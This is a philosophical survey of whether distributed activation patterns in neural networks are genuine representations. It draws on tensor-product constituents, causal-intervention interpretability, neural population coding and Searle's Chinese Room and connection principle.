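Let John be (1, 1) and Mary (1, -1). Let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved be (1, -1). Each combination of a person and a role gives four products, which four units can hold:

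- John as lover is (1, 1, 1, 1), and Mary as loved is (1, -1, -1, 1). Their sum, "John loves Mary", is (2, 0, 0, 2).
- Mary as lover is (1, 1, -1, -1), and John as loved is (1, -1, 1, -1). Their sum, "Mary loves John", is (2, 0, 0, -2).

The four units form two pairs, and averaging each pair gives the lover in either sentence. The averages are (1, 1), which is John, for "John loves Mary" and (1, -1), which is Mary, for "Mary loves John". Half the difference within each pair gives the loved person.

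Fodor and McLaughlin (1990), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, replied that these are not real constituents, because a real constituent is present whenever the whole is present. Nobody can write "John loves Mary" without writing "John". But when the four units hold (2, 0, 0, 2), they do not hold John's pattern, (1, 1, 1, 1). The second unit, for example, is at 0 because John's contribution of 1 and Mary's of -1 cancel out. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the constituents are not there, so they can't cause anything or explain systematicity.

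van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, asked what compositional structure is in the first place. The answer he developed separates two kinds. In written language, the whole literally contains its parts. In a tensor product, it doesn't, but there are reliable procedures for getting from the parts to the whole and back again. If the second kind is enough to explain systematic thought, networks don't need to have the first.

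The constituents can also have consistent effects. Suppose a later unit averages the four values. It gives 1 whenever John is the lover, including for "John loves John", (2, 0, 2, 0), and 0 whenever Mary is. Replacing the pattern for John as lover with the one for Mary as lover turns "John loves Mary", (2, 0, 0, 2), into (2, 0, -2, 0), which is the vector for "Mary loves Mary". The vector (2, 0, 0, 2) can also be split into (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2), but the first part is the same in all four sentences, so swapping it between sentences would change nothing. The first decomposition is better because of how the activity varies across sentences and how later units respond to it.

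Fodor and McLaughlin could still object that a network need not have such readers. A different network might handle "John loves Mary" and fail on "Mary loves John", so tensor products alone don't explain why systematicity is so common. This is a good objection to Smolensky's explanation of systematicity, but a network that does have the readers also has states that meet the demand for distinct effects. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, sees the disagreement as one about whether structured content needs a vehicle with matching structure. Defenders of a language of thought hold that it does, and connectionists allow that it may not.

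### A network that judges same and different

Smolensky built his constituents by hand. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, tested whether a trained network has similar constituents. They illustrated the method with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the input vector by 20 degrees, and the network answers "true" if its two hidden units add up to more than 1.8.

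The input (0, 1) becomes (-0.34, 0.94), which adds up to 0.60, so the answer is "false". The input (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the answer is "true". If hidden unit 1 represented the first input, copying its value from the (1, 1) case into the (0, 1) case should change the answer to "true". But the copy produces (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, and the answer stays "false". The answer does become "true" if a researcher rotates the hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, copies the first coordinate and then restores the rotation. The layer therefore encodes each input along its own axis, but these axes don't line up with the units.

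The main experiment used a test that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The network received two pairs of objects and had to output whether both pairs showed the same relation. The correct answer was "yes" for A, A, B, B, where the objects match within both pairs, and for A, B, C, D, where they match in neither, but "no" for A, B, C, C. The network had three layers, and each object was a list of random numbers. After 1.92 million training examples, it answered every test question correctly, including questions about objects that were not in its training data.

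A natural algorithm for this task checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. To test whether the network did the same, the researchers transplanted one result at a time from one input to another. In A, B, C, C, only the second pair matches. If they replace the first pair's result with the one from D, D, E, F, where the first pair matches, the answer should change to "yes". The score is the share of swaps in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts, and guessing scores about 0.5.

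The researchers did not know where in a layer to find the two relations, so they kept the network's weights fixed and used gradient descent to search for a rotation that made the swaps succeed. They compared the results with swaps of neighbouring groups of units, and with the closest version of the learned rotation in which each axis corresponded to one unit.

| What they swapped for each relation | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
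|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rotated dimensions of a 16-unit layer | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Two rotated dimensions | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| One rotated dimension | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Best group of neighbouring units | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Closest unit-aligned version | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

No tested group of units scored close to the rotation in the first layer. The tests covered only some of the roughly 600 million ways to choose 16 units out of 32. The rotations' scores are also the best of three runs, measured on the same examples used to find the rotations.

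A flexible search might find a successful rotation in any network, so Geiger and colleagues repeated it on networks with random weights. The search beat chance only when the hidden layer was far larger than the sixteen numbers in the input. It therefore needs some existing structure, although a very large layer can contain enough of it by accident. This test doesn't address whether more powerful alignment maps could fit an algorithm to almost any network.

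They also checked what the rotated dimensions carried, since the state for "the first pair match" might merely have stored the identities of the two objects and left the comparison to later layers. When they searched within that state for the first object's identity, the swaps scored about 0.5, so the layer seemed to carry the relation itself. BERT gave a different result on a task that depended on whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Swaps of this relation in layer 9 scored 1.00, but swaps of a single word's identity within the same state scored up to 0.98. BERT's apparent representation of the relation was really two word representations. A perfect swap score therefore doesn't establish what a vehicle represents, even when the vehicle clearly affects the output.

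### What the rotation shows about vehicles

The same-or-different network is a counterexample to the claim that distributed patterns have no parts with their own effects. Its units overlap in the information they carry, but researchers can change the first layer's encoding of one relation without changing its encoding of the other, and the network's answer changes accordingly. Researchers choose the axes for describing the layer, but the network determines whether a swap along those axes works.

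Calling these vehicles directions would be slightly inaccurate. Swapping one dimension for each relation scored 0.88, and the perfect score required eight. Any rotation within those eight dimensions would leave the swap unchanged, so the experiment identifies a subspace but gives no reason to prefer one direction inside it. The method also doesn't fix the subspace's size in advance. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that learns how many dimensions to use for each variable, and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

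Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept that such vehicles are rather abstract. They describe a circuit that computes the answer directly from all four inputs. A side variable records whether the first two inputs match, but nothing in the circuit uses it. A complicated set of changes to this circuit can still imitate setting the first relation in the usual algorithm. The vehicle would then have to be an operation on the circuit, because no set of the circuit's states could fill that role. Many people would deny that this circuit really uses the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard attribute that reaction to what we want from an explanation, which usually includes predicting what the system will do in new cases. A rotation that still works for new kinds of object is much more useful for this than changes tailored to one list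 of inputs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also ask whether a pattern spread over many units can misrepresent something. A network might nearly always follow the usual algorithm but, for one mismatched pair, enter the state it normally enters for matching pairs and then give the wrong answer. We could naturally say that this state misrepresents the pair, but a more complicated algorithm with an exception for that pair would fit the network perfectly. This is the disjunction problem, which would arise for a single unit too. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may be the better explanation if it predicts more, or if the larger system treats the odd response as something to correct.

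### Regions, overlapping vehicles and relations

Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, argues that philosophers should specify what they take to carry content in a network. He proposes regions of a layer's state space, the space of all its possible activation vectors. The proposal goes back to his doctoral thesis (Shea, 2003), which builds on Paul Churchland's work on state spaces. As in Onoo and colleagues' account, many slightly different vectors can share a content, but Shea groups them together because the rest of the network processes them alike. This fits networks that sort inputs into categories, and it explains how one state can carry two contents at once. In the two-unit layer, (2, 0) lies both in the region for "plural", where half the sum is above one half, and in the region for "past", where half the difference is above one half.

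We still have to choose how to divide the regions, though. The four words could also occupy four separate regions, in which case the vehicle for "plural" would be two of them together. If later layers respond to all plural words in the same way, that favours the larger region, whereas a separate response to each word favours the smaller ones.

Burnston, in *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, objects to a later version of Shea's view. He rejects the assumptions that each content in an algorithm has its own part of the system and that the causal steps between those parts match the algorithm's steps. His main example is an experiment by Mante and colleagues in which monkeys judged the movement or the colour of a field of dots, depending on a cue. Most of the recorded prefrontal cells responded to a mixture of movement, colour, cue and choice, and the researchers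 could separate these only by analysing the activity of the whole population.

Shea describes this system as having one vehicle for the cue and another, with two dimensions, for movement and colour. Burnston asks why it shouldn't be three vehicles, or one vehicle with three dimensions. He also sees no clear sequence of stages, since every state of the population has some value for movement, colour, cue and choice. Shea replies that lumping everything together would hide how the system does its task. Burnston thinks this supports only the weaker claim that the activity is consistent with an algorithm.

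But Burnston is not an eliminativist. He holds that a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in each content has a distinct effect on the system's dynamics, and those effects enable the system to perform its task. The vehicles can use exactly the same cells. The same-or-different network meets this condition, since changing either relation has its own effect on the answer. It also has more of the structure he rejects than his own example does. The two relations occupy separate dimensions in the first layer, and the swaps fail in later layers, as expected if the network had already combined the relations into an answer. His objection to matching parts with contents is therefore stronger if a part has to be a group of cells than if it can be a subspace.

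Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, doubts that there is one right kind of vehicle even within a single network. He distinguishes contents stored in the weights from contents carried by activation vectors, a distinction that limits Ramsey and colleagues' argument. He thinks that in language models, directions carry some contents and distances between activation vectors carry others. Attention heads multiply vectors together and so respond to the relations between those vectors. An older recurrent network, which compresses its input into one hidden vector, has no operation for comparing the vectors of different words. By Mallory's account, the distances between its vectors therefore represent nothing, which agrees with Williams's condition of causal sensitivity.

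Mallory originally required a one-to-one match between vehicles and contents for this kind of representation. He dropped that requirement after an exchange with the philosopher Corey Maley, because it would rule out redundancy. Two vehicles can now have the same content as long as the mapping preserves the relevant relations. Without this change, the many nearby vectors in one of Shea's regions could not all represent the same thing.

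## How population coding in the brain compares

Neuroscientists have long treated patterns of activity across many cells as representations. In a population code, many neurons together carry a quantity, such as the direction of a movement, that no single neuron carries. If such a pattern counts as a representation in a monkey's brain, anyone who denies that a similar pattern in an artificial network is a representation needs to explain the difference.

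### The population vector

Apostolos Georgopoulos, Andrew Schwartz and Ronald Kettner published the standard example of population coding in 1986. They trained rhesus monkeys to hold down a button at shoulder height and then reach for whichever of eight other buttons lit up. These were 12.5 cm away, in different directions in three-dimensional space. As the monkeys reached, the researchers recorded the activity of single cells in the part of the motor cortex that controls the arm.

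Of the 282 cells they studied, 224 fitted a simple rule. Each fired fastest for reaches in one preferred direction and more slowly the further a reach departed from it:

d(M) = b + k cos θ

Here d(M) is the cell's firing rate for movement M, b is its baseline rate, k measures how strongly direction affects the rate, and θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction. One cell had a baseline of 17.4 impulses per second and a k of 17.3, so its rate varied from almost zero to about 35. No cell responded to only one or two neighbouring directions.

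A cell like this can't identify a direction by itself, because it fires equally fast for all directions at the same angle from its preferred one. Georgopoulos and his colleagues therefore gave each cell an arrow along its preferred direction, Cᵢ, made the arrow as long as the cell's departure from its baseline, and added up the arrows:

P(M) = Σ [dᵢ(M) - bᵢ] Cᵢ

The sum is the population vector. Across the eight targets, it pointed on average 15.8 degrees away from the actual movement.

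Four imaginary neurons on a flat surface are enough to show the arithmetic. They prefer 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and each fires at 20 + 10 cos θ. For a reach at 30 degrees, they give the following values:

| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Rate minus 20 | Contribution (across, up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.7 | 8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
| 90° | 25 | 5 | (0, 5) |
| 180° | 11.3 | -8.7 | (8.7, 0) |
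| 270° | 15 | -5 | (0, 5) |

A neuron that fires below its baseline pushes the sum away from its preferred direction, so the third and fourth neurons contribute as much as the first and second. The total is (17.3, 10), an arrow at 30 degrees. On its own, the second neuron's rate of 25 would fit a reach at 150 degrees just as well. Without the first neuron, the total would be (8.7, 10), which still gives a direction, but one about 19 degrees off, at 49 degrees. In the real data, vectors computed from 12 randomly chosen cells were off by an average of 29.7 degrees.

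The population vector is a linear probe. In the example, its first coordinate is the 0-degree neuron's firing rate minus the 180-degree neuron's, and its second is the same difference for the other pair. The coordinates are readings along two perpendicular directions in a four-dimensional activation space, much like the readings for number and tense in the two-unit layer.

Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets*, described the same code in a population of 475 cells. Related experiments tested whether the activity was just a by-product of the moving arm. When monkeys had to wait up to three seconds before reaching, the population vector pointed towards the coming movement while the arm was still.

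### Concept cells and mixed selectivity

Some neurons seem to represent much more specific things. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and his colleagues reported recordings from people with epilepsy, whose doctors had placed electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. One cell responded to various photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Another responded to photographs and drawings of Halle Berry and also to her written name, which looks nothing like her face. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells.

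Concept cells probably form a sparse population code, in which a small fraction of cells respond to each thing, although each cell looks like a local representation of one person. Quiroga and his colleagues had recorded a tiny fraction of the region's cells and shown each patient only about a hundred pictures. If just one cell had responded to Jennifer Aniston, they would almost certainly have missed it. Many cells must therefore respond to her, and each may also respond to things the patients were never shown. *The critical dimension of memory engrams and an optimal number of senses* likewise places such cells inside larger, sparse ensembles that store memories. This code then differs in degree from the motor cortex's, where most cells respond to each thing.

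Other cells respond to several unrelated variables at once, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. In a 2013 study, Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and their colleagues analysed it in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. Depending on the task, the monkeys then either recognised the sequence or reproduced it. Many cells responded to particular combinations of task and object, so their activity was not just the sum of a task effect and an object effect.

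A cell that responds to a combination of variables, rather than adding up their separate effects, can let later cells read new distinctions linearly. Both units in the two-unit layer only add the effects of number and tense, so no linear probe can read "plural or past but not both" from them. If a third unit is added that is 1 only for "were", then unit 1 minus twice unit 3 is 0 for "is", 1 for "are", 1 for "was" and 0 for "were", which matches that property. Rigotti and his colleagues found that the activity supported fewer such distinctions on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, as one would expect if the monkeys relied on them.

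Burnston notes that mixed selectivity is widespread in perceptual and frontal areas and also occurs below the cortex, so the brain's codes look more like hidden layers than they do in the tidy four-neuron example.

### Stimulating the cells

Being able to read direction from motor cortex does not show that the brain uses it, and inferring that it does would be a case of the decoder's dictum. Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome obtained stronger evidence in 1990 from MT, a visual area specialised for motion. Neighbouring cells in MT tend to prefer similar directions, so a small electric current can activate a cluster of cells with mostly similar preferences.

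Monkeys watched a field of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and reported which of two opposite directions they saw. When the researchers stimulated a cluster of cells, the monkeys' reports shifted towards the direction those cells preferred. In Harding's terms, this comes close to a "modify" intervention, because the change in behaviour matched the content the researchers had assigned to the cells beforehand.

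If the four imaginary neurons coded visual motion, adding 7.3 impulses per second to the 90-degree neuron would turn the population vector from 30 degrees to 45. But the same bias would appear if the brain simply followed the most active cluster, and a choice between two opposite directions cannot distinguish these rules. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the monkeys used MT activity to judge motion, but not that their brains computed a population vector.

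### Four dimensions of evidence

In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2026), Pohl, Walker and colleagues sort findings like these into four kinds. They write s for the feature of interest, r for the neural response and n for any other feature. In their example of people deciding whether to eat an apple, s is the apple's ripeness and n might be its colour. H is entropy and I is mutual information, as before.

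- Sensitivity, I(s; r) / H(s), is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes.
- Specificity, I(s; r) / H(r), is the share of the response's variation that the feature explains.
- Invariance, 1 - I(n; r | s) / H(r | s), equals 1 if other features make no difference to the response once the feature of interest is fixed.
- Functionality is a causal matter: later processes that depend on the feature must get their information about it from this response.

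The two-unit layer shows how much these scores depend on the choice of vehicle. If s is number, n is tense, and the four words are equally common, then number has an entropy of 1 bit and the whole activation vector, which identifies the word, has an entropy of 2 bits.

| Candidate vehicle | Sensitivity to number | Specificity to number | Invariance to tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0 |
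| Both units together | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half the sum of the units | 1 | 1 | complete |

Grammatical number completely determines half the sum, so there is no variation left for tense to explain, and the invariance formula divides zero by zero. The direction for "plural" scores better than either a single unit or the whole layer, which is a reason to treat the direction as the vehicle of the representation, provided that later layers respond to it.

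Sensitivity is well established in MT, since researchers can predict the direction of motion from the cells' responses. A single cell is less specific to direction, because MT cells also respond to other properties of motion, such as speed. Pohl and colleagues point out that a response with mixed selectivity is specific only to the combination of features that drives it. Besides the stimulation experiment, they cite studies in which damaging MT in monkeys, or suppressing the corresponding human area with magnetic pulses, specifically impaired motion perception. In another experiment, monkeys viewed a transparent cylinder on a flat screen, which can appear to rotate in either direction. MT activity predicted which direction the monkeys would report, so it is linked to what they perceived and not just to the image.

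Othello-GPT does well on the same tests. Linear probes decode the owner of each square almost perfectly, so sensitivity is high. The full activation vector carries information about all 64 squares, so it can't be very specific to one, but the direction for a single square is a better candidate. The low error counts after edits to a single square indirectly support invariance. The evidence of functionality is stronger than in MT, because stimulating MT made one of two answers more likely, whereas editing Othello-GPT's activations produced nearly the right set of legal moves out of dozens of squares.

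The framework also helps to explain why the retina need not represent dogs, even though it carries more information about them than later visual areas do. Later stages of processing can improve specificity and invariance, but not sensitivity. Sophisticated models can decode an object's category from early visual areas, but cells in the inferior temporal cortex, a much later stage, are more specific to category and less affected by the object's orientation. They are therefore better candidates for representing dogs.

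The scores can still mislead if researchers leave out a relevant feature. If all the ripe apples in an experiment are red, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Researchers can avoid this by measuring sensitivity with the other feature held fixed, I(s; r | n) / H(s | n), for example by testing ripe and unripe apples that are all green. The four words in the two-unit layer don't allow this for "plural" and "ends in -re". Fixing the ending also fixes whether the word is plural, so H(s | n) is zero and the measure is undefined.

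### The parity argument

The parity argument starts from the fact that neuroscientists accept population codes as representations because of the kinds of evidence that Pohl and colleagues describe. Researchers can find the same kinds of evidence for patterns in hidden layers, so anyone who treats like cases alike should accept these patterns as representations too.

Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. He argues that a system can behave intelligently only if its internal states reflect the structure of the world, because the number of possible situations grows too fast for any other approach. Twenty yes-or-no properties already allow more than a million combinations, and each further property doubles the total. A system that exploited no regularities would need experience of a large share of these combinations. This is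 a good reason to expect capable networks to contain some structured states, but it doesn't establish which state of a given network represents what, so it can't replace evidence about particular vehicles.

The argument can also support doubts about representation as easily as confidence in it. Krakauer and Ramsey, who see only causal mediators in the neural evidence, could accept the comparison and conclude that neither system's patterns are representations. Sprevak and Fallon report that they want a higher standard, which might depend on how higher-level computations use a state. Searle would reject the first premise for brain states that could never become conscious, because he denies that they have genuine mental content.

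### Who decodes a neural code

Romain Brette, a theoretical neuroscientist, objected in 2019 that talk of neural codes confuses the experimenter's position with the brain's. An experimenter can observe both the stimulus and the neural activity and work out how they correspond, but the brain has access only to the activity. Calling the activity a code suggests that something in the brain can look up what it stands for, when only the experimenter has the mapping needed to do that.

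The population vector is vulnerable to this objection. Calculating it requires each cell's baseline firing rate and preferred direction, which Georgopoulos and his colleagues estimated by comparing firing rates with observed movements. They also recorded the cells one at a time, so each vector combined activity from different trials and didn't describe any single event in the monkey's brain. They suggested using the vector to monitor the brain, which doesn't require the brain to compute it.

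A defender can reply that a downstream neuron doesn't need a separate record of what its inputs mean. A neuron that the 0-degree cell excites and the 180-degree cell inhibits responds to the first coordinate of the population vector, because the strengths of its connections play the role that the preferred directions play in the formula. Under the definition in *Time Is of the Essence*, a neural code must consist of differences in activity that the rest of the nervous system uses to achieve some function. Mallory similarly holds, in *Representation in LLMs*, that variations in a medium matter for the format of a representation only if the system's operations are sensitive to them.

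This reply shows how the brain could read the code, but researchers still have to find a circuit that does. In motor cortex, the cells could plausibly be driving muscles instead. The force that a muscle contributes to a reach varies gradually with direction, so a cell that simply drives muscles could roughly follow the cosine rule. Emanuel Todorov argued in 2000 that direct control of muscles would explain many of the reported links between motor cortex and movement direction. The population vector could then be accurate even if nothing downstream used the activity as a representation of direction. Brette's objection is therefore much stronger against the population vector than against the claim that MT represents motion, because stimulating MT changed the monkeys' judgements.

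Daniel Burnston and the neuroscientist Tomás Ryan accept that the brain has representations but question the usual evidence for them. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary, the two think the debate wrongly assumed that neural representation rests on single neurons encoding information in their spikes. They instead treat talk of representation as a commitment to "latent structures" that govern the whole organism's behaviour. These structures could take various physical forms, some of which would make the responses of isolated neurons largely irrelevant.

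On their view, a unit or direction that responds reliably to plural nouns would not be enough for a parallel with the brain, however closely it resembled a tuned neuron. A better parallel would be a state that organises many kinds of behaviour, as the state for "France" seems to do when Claude answers questions about capitals, languages and continents. The parity argument could still work, but it would have to rest on fewer cases that meet a stricter standard.

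Some critics question whether neuroscience has identified the vehicles of representation. Mace, in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, argues that the boundaries of neural ensembles are often arbitrary and depend on the precision of the instruments. If a researcher adds a few neurons to the group that supposedly stores a memory, it is unclear whether the new description is a better account of the same vehicle or an account of a different one. *Neural Representations Unobserved* claims more broadly that nobody has observed a map-like representation, which must resemble what it represents, in neuronal activity at any scale. Someone who accepts either argument can't take the neural case as a secure starting point.

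*Population-Level Representations and Computations Afford Causal Explanations* defends the vehicles by arguing that a population-level variable is a cause if changing it, while holding other relevant variables fixed, changes what the system does. Mixed selectivity would rule out a separate group of cells for each content, but this account doesn't require one. The paper adds that population-level patterns can remain stable across animals and despite changes in individual neurons, so they may be better suited to explaining a cognitive ability than a list of firing rates. Experiments on artificial networks, such as the swaps in the same-or-different network, use the same causal standard.

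### Differences between brains and artificial networks

The second premise claims that hidden layers share the relevant properties of population codes. One difference is that neurons are noisy, firing at somewhat different rates even when the same event happens twice. If the 180-degree neuron in the example fired four extra impulses per second, the population vector would turn from 30 degrees to about 37. With many cells, independent variations like this tend to cancel out. A trained network normally produces the same activation vector every time it receives the same input, so spreading a property over many units doesn't serve this purpose. Similar-looking codes in the two systems may therefore have arisen for different reasons, but this doesn't affect whether each code carries information that its system uses.

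Neurons in the brain are sparsely connected, so a probe may combine signals that no neuron combines. In many artificial layers, each unit receives input from the whole previous layer, so decoding is, in this respect, better evidence of usable information in the artificial network than in the brain.

Researchers also have far better access to artificial networks, where they can change one direction without changing the rest of the vector. An electrode in MT activates a cluster of cells whose membership nobody knows precisely. Better access gives better evidence, but it doesn't make a state more of a representation. Someone who accepts the neural cases on weaker evidence therefore can't reject the artificial ones for lack of proof.

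Goals and needs are a more serious difference. The monkeys in the reaching experiment got a drink only if they reached in the right direction. Sprevak and Fallon describe the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell's proposal to understand neural representation by starting from relations between an organism and its surroundings that are good or bad for its continued existence. A language model has no body to feed or protect. If meaning depends on such needs, an activation vector could match a population code on all four of Pohl and colleagues' dimensions and still represent nothing.

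None of the four dimensions directly measures whether anything matters to the system. Functionality comes closest, but it requires only that later processes use the information. A defender of parity could reply, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do, that training gives a network's states functions much as evolution and learning do for an animal's. Those functions would supply a standard of success and failure without a body. Shea suggests another possible difference, in agency. He argues that an agent's representations must be coherent in some sense, and that it needs a mechanism to keep them so. An animal that could not reconcile its estimates of where its arm and the food were would soon go hungry. A language model can give inconsistent answers in separate conversations without consequences for itself, unless its training penalised the inconsistency.

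## Searle's distinction between genuine and as-if meaning

The philosopher John Searle argued that meaning depends on consciousness, which is a different reason to doubt that a network's states mean anything. If he was right, a direction in a network could pass every test of information, use and error and still represent plural only figuratively, as when we call a dry lawn thirsty.

### A thirsty person, a French sentence and a thirsty lawn

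In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief about Paris has it, and so does a desire for water. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compares three sentences that seem to ascribe intentionality.

| Sentence | Literally true? | Source of the intentionality | Searle's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am thirsty" | yes | the speaker's own desire to drink | intrinsic |
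| "In French, 'j'ai grand soif' means 'I am very thirsty'" | yes | the people who speak French | derived |
| "My lawn is thirsty" | no | none | as-if |

The speaker's thirst is a fact about the speaker, whatever anyone else thinks. The French sentence also has a real meaning, but only because of how people use it, and the same words could have meant something else or nothing. Maps and portraits get their meaning from people too. The lawn has no intentionality at all. Searle insists that as-if intentionality is not a weaker form of real intentionality. We call the lawn thirsty because we would be thirsty in its condition, and this is harmless as long as nobody takes it literally.

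Searle's main argument for the distinction is that without it everything would be mental. A falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and followed the rule S = ½gt² to get there. He also quotes a pharmacology article that calls the gut a "highly intelligent organ", and asks whether anyone believes the gut makes decisions as the brain does.

These examples show that we need to draw a line somewhere, but not necessarily where Searle draws it. The conditions of information, use and error already exclude the stone. It has no internal state that carries information about the earth's centre and that an experimenter could alter to make it fall somewhere else, and it can't be mistaken about where the centre is. The gut is a harder case, because it senses the thickness of food and adjusts its contractions accordingly. A realist might accept that some of its nerve cells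 represent thickness without supposing that the gut thinks.

### Where "this direction represents plural" belongs

By Searle's standard, the direction's content could be intrinsic only if the network were conscious. He was confident his own computer wasn't conscious, though he admitted he couldn't prove it.

The words a language model prints have derived meaning because they mean something to English speakers, but nobody uses the direction (1, 1) to say anything. A researcher who labels it "plural" does not give it that meaning. If all French speakers began using "soif" for hunger, it would mean hunger, whereas a researcher who labels a direction "coffee" can be wrong, as the direction that responded to "coffin" suggests. The direction would acquire derived meaning if people came to rely on it as a sign. For example, if a grammar checker had a lamp that lit up whenever half the sum of the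 two units exceeded one half, the lamp would mean "plural" in the way that the mercury in a thermometer means a temperature.

Searle also denies that training could give the direction for "plural" content by giving it a function. Daniel Dennett (1993), in his *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, points out that for Searle even the heart has no function apart from the ones people attribute to it, and only things that conscious makers design have real functions. Dennett thinks this leads to the absurd result that aeroplane wings are for flying and eagles' wings are not. Engineers decide what a trained network as a whole is for, but none of them designed the direction for "plural", so Searle would have to say that its meaning is only as-if, like the lawn's thirst.

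### The Chinese Room

Searle published his most famous argument in 1980. He imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he uses the rules, which identify characters only by their shapes, to assemble replies. The replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. He later set out the argument in premises:

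1. Programs are formal, meaning that they specify operations on symbols without regard to what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents, since thoughts are about things.
3. Formal operations on symbols are not enough, by themselves, to produce content.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, to produce a mind.

The Chinese room is meant to support the third premise. Searle does everything a computer would do to run the program, but he still doesn't understand Chinese. Critics answered that he is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand. Searle replied that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would contain the whole system and still not understand. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because the memorised program might have states of its own that he can't access.

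The brain simulator reply is closer to the case of neural networks. It supposes that the program copies, synapse by synapse, the firing of neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. If the speaker understands the questions, the simulation should too. Searle responded by imagining that the man in the room opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. Neither the man nor the pipes seem to understand Chinese. Searle concluded that the simulation reproduces the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to cause mental states, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

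By 1990 many researchers were working on networks of simple units running in parallel, and Searle extended his Chinese room argument to them. He imagined a "Chinese gym", a hall full of people who speak only English and do the work of a network's units and connections. None of them understands Chinese, and Searle saw no way for the hall as a whole to learn what Chinese words mean.

Paul and Patricia Churchland answered him in the same issue of *Scientific American*. They pointed out that no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English, so it is irrelevant that no person in the gym understands Chinese. They also calculated that a gym on the scale of a brain would need about 10¹⁴ people, one for each connection, which is more than the population of ten thousand earths. Intuitions about an ordinary gym may be a poor guide to one that size.

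The Churchlands objected mainly to Searle's third premise. They imagined someone in the nineteenth century arguing that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves, because a man who waves a magnet around in a dark room produces no visible light. He does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see. The darkness would have been no evidence against the theory, and the Churchlands thought the apparent lack of understanding in Searle's room was no better as evidence about minds. They didn't claim to know that a network could think, and they thought only research into how brains work could settle the question.

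Spreading the processing over many units makes less difference to Searle's Chinese room argument than it may seem. One clerk with a pencil can work through a network's arithmetic unit by unit and get the same numbers as a hall full of clerks, only more slowly. So if the original argument shows that computation isn't enough for understanding, it shows this for networks too. Likewise, anyone who replies that the whole system can understand when many people run it can give the same reply when one person does.

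Moving from the room to the gym changes what the symbols are. In the original room, each character already means something in Chinese. The workers in the gym pass one another numbers such as 0.3, and if anything has content, it is a pattern over many of these numbers. David Chalmers argued in 1992 that this makes Searle's intuition less persuasive for networks, because the patterns could have meaning even if the individual numbers don't. Searle could reply that a pattern of meaningless numbers is still only a formal pattern, but that would restate his premise.

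Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that a program is insufficient *by itself* for genuine meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière could agree, since they think content also depends on training history and causal links to the world, neither of which is included in a description of the program.

### The connection principle

When the Chinese Room appeared, Searle already believed that meaning requires consciousness. In a 1980 commentary on *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Grover Maxwell quotes him as saying that only beings capable of conscious states can have intentional ones. Maxwell notes that Searle admitted he did not know how to demonstrate this, but in 1992 Searle offered an argument for it.

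Searle thinks people literally have unconscious beliefs. Someone in a dreamless sleep, for example, still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado. He also observes that every belief or desire presents its object under some aspects and not others, a feature he calls its aspectual shape. A person who knows no chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O. Behaviour can't determine whether an unconscious desire is for water or for H₂O, because anyone looking for water is also looking for H₂O. Searle thinks facts about neurons can't determine this either, since a description of their firing doesn't specify aspects unless we add a law that connects the two.

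But while the person is unconscious, there is nothing in their head except neurons and what neurons do. Searle argues that an unconscious state has its aspectual shape because it can cause a conscious thought with that shape. He concludes that every unconscious intentional state is, in principle, accessible to consciousness, and he calls this the connection principle. He calls the accessible states "shallow unconscious" and the rest "deep unconscious", and he denies that deep unconscious states have intentionality.

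The contents "plural" and "calls for a plural verb" are related much as "water" and "H₂O" are. If nothing in the two-unit layer or its effects favours one over the other, Searle would conclude that the layer represents neither.

Searle's principle also applies to brains. Dennett notes that Noam Chomsky attributed unconscious principles of grammar to the brain, and that the vision scientist David Marr attributed an early sketch of the visible scene to it. Both insisted that people can't bring these representations to mind as they would a memory, so by Searle's principle they are only as-if representations. Searle accepted this, and said that the processes behind judgements of distance have no mental content at all.

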